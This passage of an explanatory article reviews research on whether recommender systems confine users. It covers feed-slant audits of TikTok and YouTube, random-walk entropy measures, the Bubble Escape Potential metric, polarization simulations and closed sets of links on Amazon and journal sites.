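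Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side, most of it critical of Democrats. Likes, comments and other engagement measures did not explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They classified only videos with an English transcript, about a quarter of the recommendations. Because they had no link structure, they measured the contents of feeds directly. This method shows whether two groups receive different mixtures of content, but it gives no hitting time.

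### Slanted recommendations and opinions

Even an accurate model of what people see does not show whether that content changes their minds. Liu and colleagues tested for such an effect in four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site built to look like YouTube. The recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers removed and redirected some of them.

In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the previous video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. After five videos, participants answered questions about policy, their feelings towards the other party and their trust in the media. The fourth experiment compared video sequences of constant extremity with sequences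 that became more extreme. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The starting video did have detectable effects on people with moderate views, so the opinion measures could register some changes.

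A random clicker would take 4 clicks on average to reach the other side in the slanted version and 2 in the balanced one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of doubling the hitting time in a short session, not of spending years in a cluster with a score in the hundreds. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. The results do make it hard to argue that a few slanted sessions radicalize most viewers.

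### Walks for different kinds of reader

Some researchers vary how the random walker behaves. Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019), in *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, collected the film recommendations on IMDb, Google Play and Netflix's DVD site. Their walkers started from ten popular films and took 400 steps per walk. They varied how often a walker ignored the recommendations and jumped to a random film, from 0 to 100 percent of the time in increments of 10 percentage points.

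They measured variety by entropy. If a walker views a share p(i) of films from genre i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i).

Entropy is zero when all the films a viewer watches belong to the same genre and highest when all genres are equally common. With logarithms to base 2, a viewer who splits 20 films evenly between two genres has an entropy of 1. If 19 of the films come from one genre and 1 from the other, the entropy is 0.29. Another measure, evenness, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of films seen in each genre.

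Following recommendations on IMDb gave walkers a more even mixture of genres than on Netflix or Google Play. Evenness on IMDb hardly depended on how often walkers ignored the recommendations and jumped, while on the other two sites it rose as they jumped more often. Netflix gave walkers more variety than IMDb in walks of up to about 200 steps, but less in longer ones. By genre assortativity, which only counts links, Netflix was the most diverse of the three, at 0.07 against 0.15 for IMDb and 0.40 for Google Play. The comparison with Google Play is partly unfair because that site used 15 genres and the others used 29, and entropy can be higher with more categories.

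Roth and colleagues calculated entropy over individual videos instead of topics. From each starting video, they collected recommendations up to three clicks away and ran 100,000 walks of up to 20 steps. Smaller graphs tended to have higher entropy, with a correlation of −0.71. Popular starting videos tended to have small, densely linked surroundings, where walkers saw many different videos on fewer topics. Six people rated the recommendations without knowing the entropy scores and found those around the highest-entropy videos the most alike. High entropy here meant confinement in subject matter, so choosing videos or topics as the categories can reverse the interpretation.

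Part of the negative correlation may come from where data collection stopped. An average graph had 3,179 videos, but the researchers collected recommendations only for the roughly 350 within two clicks of the start. A walk that reaches any other video cannot continue, because that video's recommendations were not collected. This should happen sooner in a large, spread-out graph, so the walk visits fewer videos and the entropy is lower.

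### Bubble Escape Potential

A narrow feed may reflect a narrow taste rather than confinement by the system. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a measure, Bubble Escape Potential (BEP), meant to separate the two. It compares the recommendations that simulated users receive when they explore with those the same users receive when they rely on the system.

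A language model plays each user, with tastes summarised from a real person's history. In one run, its instructions are to watch some items outside those tastes. In the other, they are to trust the recommendations and watch the top-ranked items first. After each round, the researchers retrain the recommender on the users' choices. Let D(u, t) be the number of different categories recommended to user u in round t when exploring, and D′(u, t) the number when passive. Then

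BEP = average over rounds of [Σ D(u, t) / Σ D′(u, t)],

where the sums run over users. If explorers see 12 genres on average and passive users see 9, the score is 1.33. A higher score means that trying to escape makes more difference.

Feng and colleagues ran eight rounds with 200 users on film and book data. On films, a recommender that chose at random scored 1.35, while TiCoSeRec, an accurate system that relies on the order of a person's past choices, scored 1.24. The more accurate systems they tested tended to score lower. In one comparison, exploring changed the variety of recommendations more than switching recommenders did.

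The random recommender ignores what users do, so if both groups received lists of the same length, they would see the same number of genres on average and the score would be 1. The most likely reason it scored 1.35 is that the explorers, whose activity level was set to the maximum, looked at more pages of recommendations. If so, BEP partly measures how much people browse. With weaker instructions, the scores fell to 1.20 for the random recommender and 1.05 for TiCoSeRec, so scores are comparable only under the same instructions.

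Replacing 30 percent of the recommendations with random items lowered the score, and the score returned to its original level only when about 70 percent were random. Feng and colleagues conclude that mild randomness does not help people escape. But the score is a ratio, so it can fall even when everybody sees more genres. If random items add two genres to both lists in the example above, the explorers see 14 and the passive users 11, and the score falls from 1.33 to 1.27.

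The simulated users also resemble real users only roughly. Their choices matched real users' preferences about 70 percent of the time, and they gave the lowest rating to 0.1 percent of films, while real users gave it to 5.6 percent.

### When users change the graph

Recommenders learn from clicks, so users help build the graph they browse. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the variety offered to passive users fell over the first rounds and then levelled off. For explorers, variety rose under three of the four systems shown, but not under TiCoSeRec.

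Feedback can make each person's choices more varied while making everyone's choices more alike. If a recommender leads 1,000 people to try the same five songs, all new to them, each person's listening becomes more varied, but total listening becomes more concentrated. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews evidence for this "diversity paradox" and studies in which recommendations narrowed what people chose.

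In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, people changed their opinions and replaced accounts they disagreed with. To show whether the network split or opinions diverged first, the researchers plotted segregation against polarization, both from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the path. The area is close to 1 if the network splits fully before opinions diverge, and close to 0 if opinions diverge first.

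Whether segregation or polarization came first depended on whether people were quicker to change their opinions or to replace the accounts they followed. When opinions changed slowly, people had time to replace accounts, so segregation came first. Recommending posts close to a user's own opinion strengthened this pattern when social influence and account replacement were about equally strong. In some cases where social influence was much stronger, the same recommendations made polarization come first.

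In simulations without reposting, networks that segregated early almost always ended in agreement, but with reposting many of them split into opposing camps. Zhao and colleagues think that reposts preserved small differences between clusters that would otherwise have disappeared. A rising segregation score can therefore be an early warning of polarization, but it does not predict what people will eventually believe. The simulated users followed simple rules, and nobody has yet checked the results against the history of a real platform.

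### What the platform offers

Wang and colleagues stress the difference between exposure (what a system shows) and preference (what people choose). A graph score with evenly weighted links measures only exposure. Exposure is useful to know even if no real person behaves like the walker, because a platform controls its recommendations but not its users' tastes.

The clearest findings of this kind concern closed sets, which are groups of items that no reader can leave by following recommendations, whatever their taste or memory. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Information cocoons in online navigation*, looked for closed sets in the recommendations on the websites of two scientific journals and among Amazon's Kindle books. On Amazon they found 1,181, which together contained 10,859 of the 119,636 books.

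How much this matters again depends on how many clicks the walker makes. The researchers ran walks of 119,636 clicks, the number of items in the graph, and about 95 percent of visits fell inside closed sets. No real user clicks that many times. If books in closed sets received a typical share of links, a walk on Amazon would enter a closed set after about 11 clicks, which a user could make in one session. The same estimate for the website of the journal *PNAS* is 143 clicks.

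Hou and colleagues also shuffled the links while keeping every item's degree. The closed sets disappeared and walkers reached far more items, so hubs alone were not the cause. Similarity-based recommendations tend to create closed sets because two items that are both similar to a third are often similar to each other. Recommending five items chosen at random from the ten most similar, instead of always the top five, removed many of the closed sets in simulations. In a one-week test on the Chinese video site iQiyi, this change raised the share of clicks that led to a video play from 73.12 to 73.22 percent. The test did not measure whether viewers saw a wider range of videos.

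Scores for routes that exist are more trustworthy when they hold for several kinds of reader. In the six-page example, an analyst could report that r1 is 4 to 12 clicks from blue for readers whose tastes differ by up to a factor of three in either direction. Adding a link from r1 to a blue page would reduce the number of clicks for all of them, by different amounts.

Where a site records clicks, an analyst can calculate the radius twice on the same graph, once with equal weights and once with weights based on how often people follow each link. Haddadan and colleagues had these click weights for Wikipedia. If the radius is low with equal weights and high with click weights, the page has routes out but readers rarely take them, because of their tastes or because of where the links appear on the page. Adding more links would help less than the equal-weight radius would lead an analyst to expect.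 If both are high, the page has few routes out and an editor can add some.
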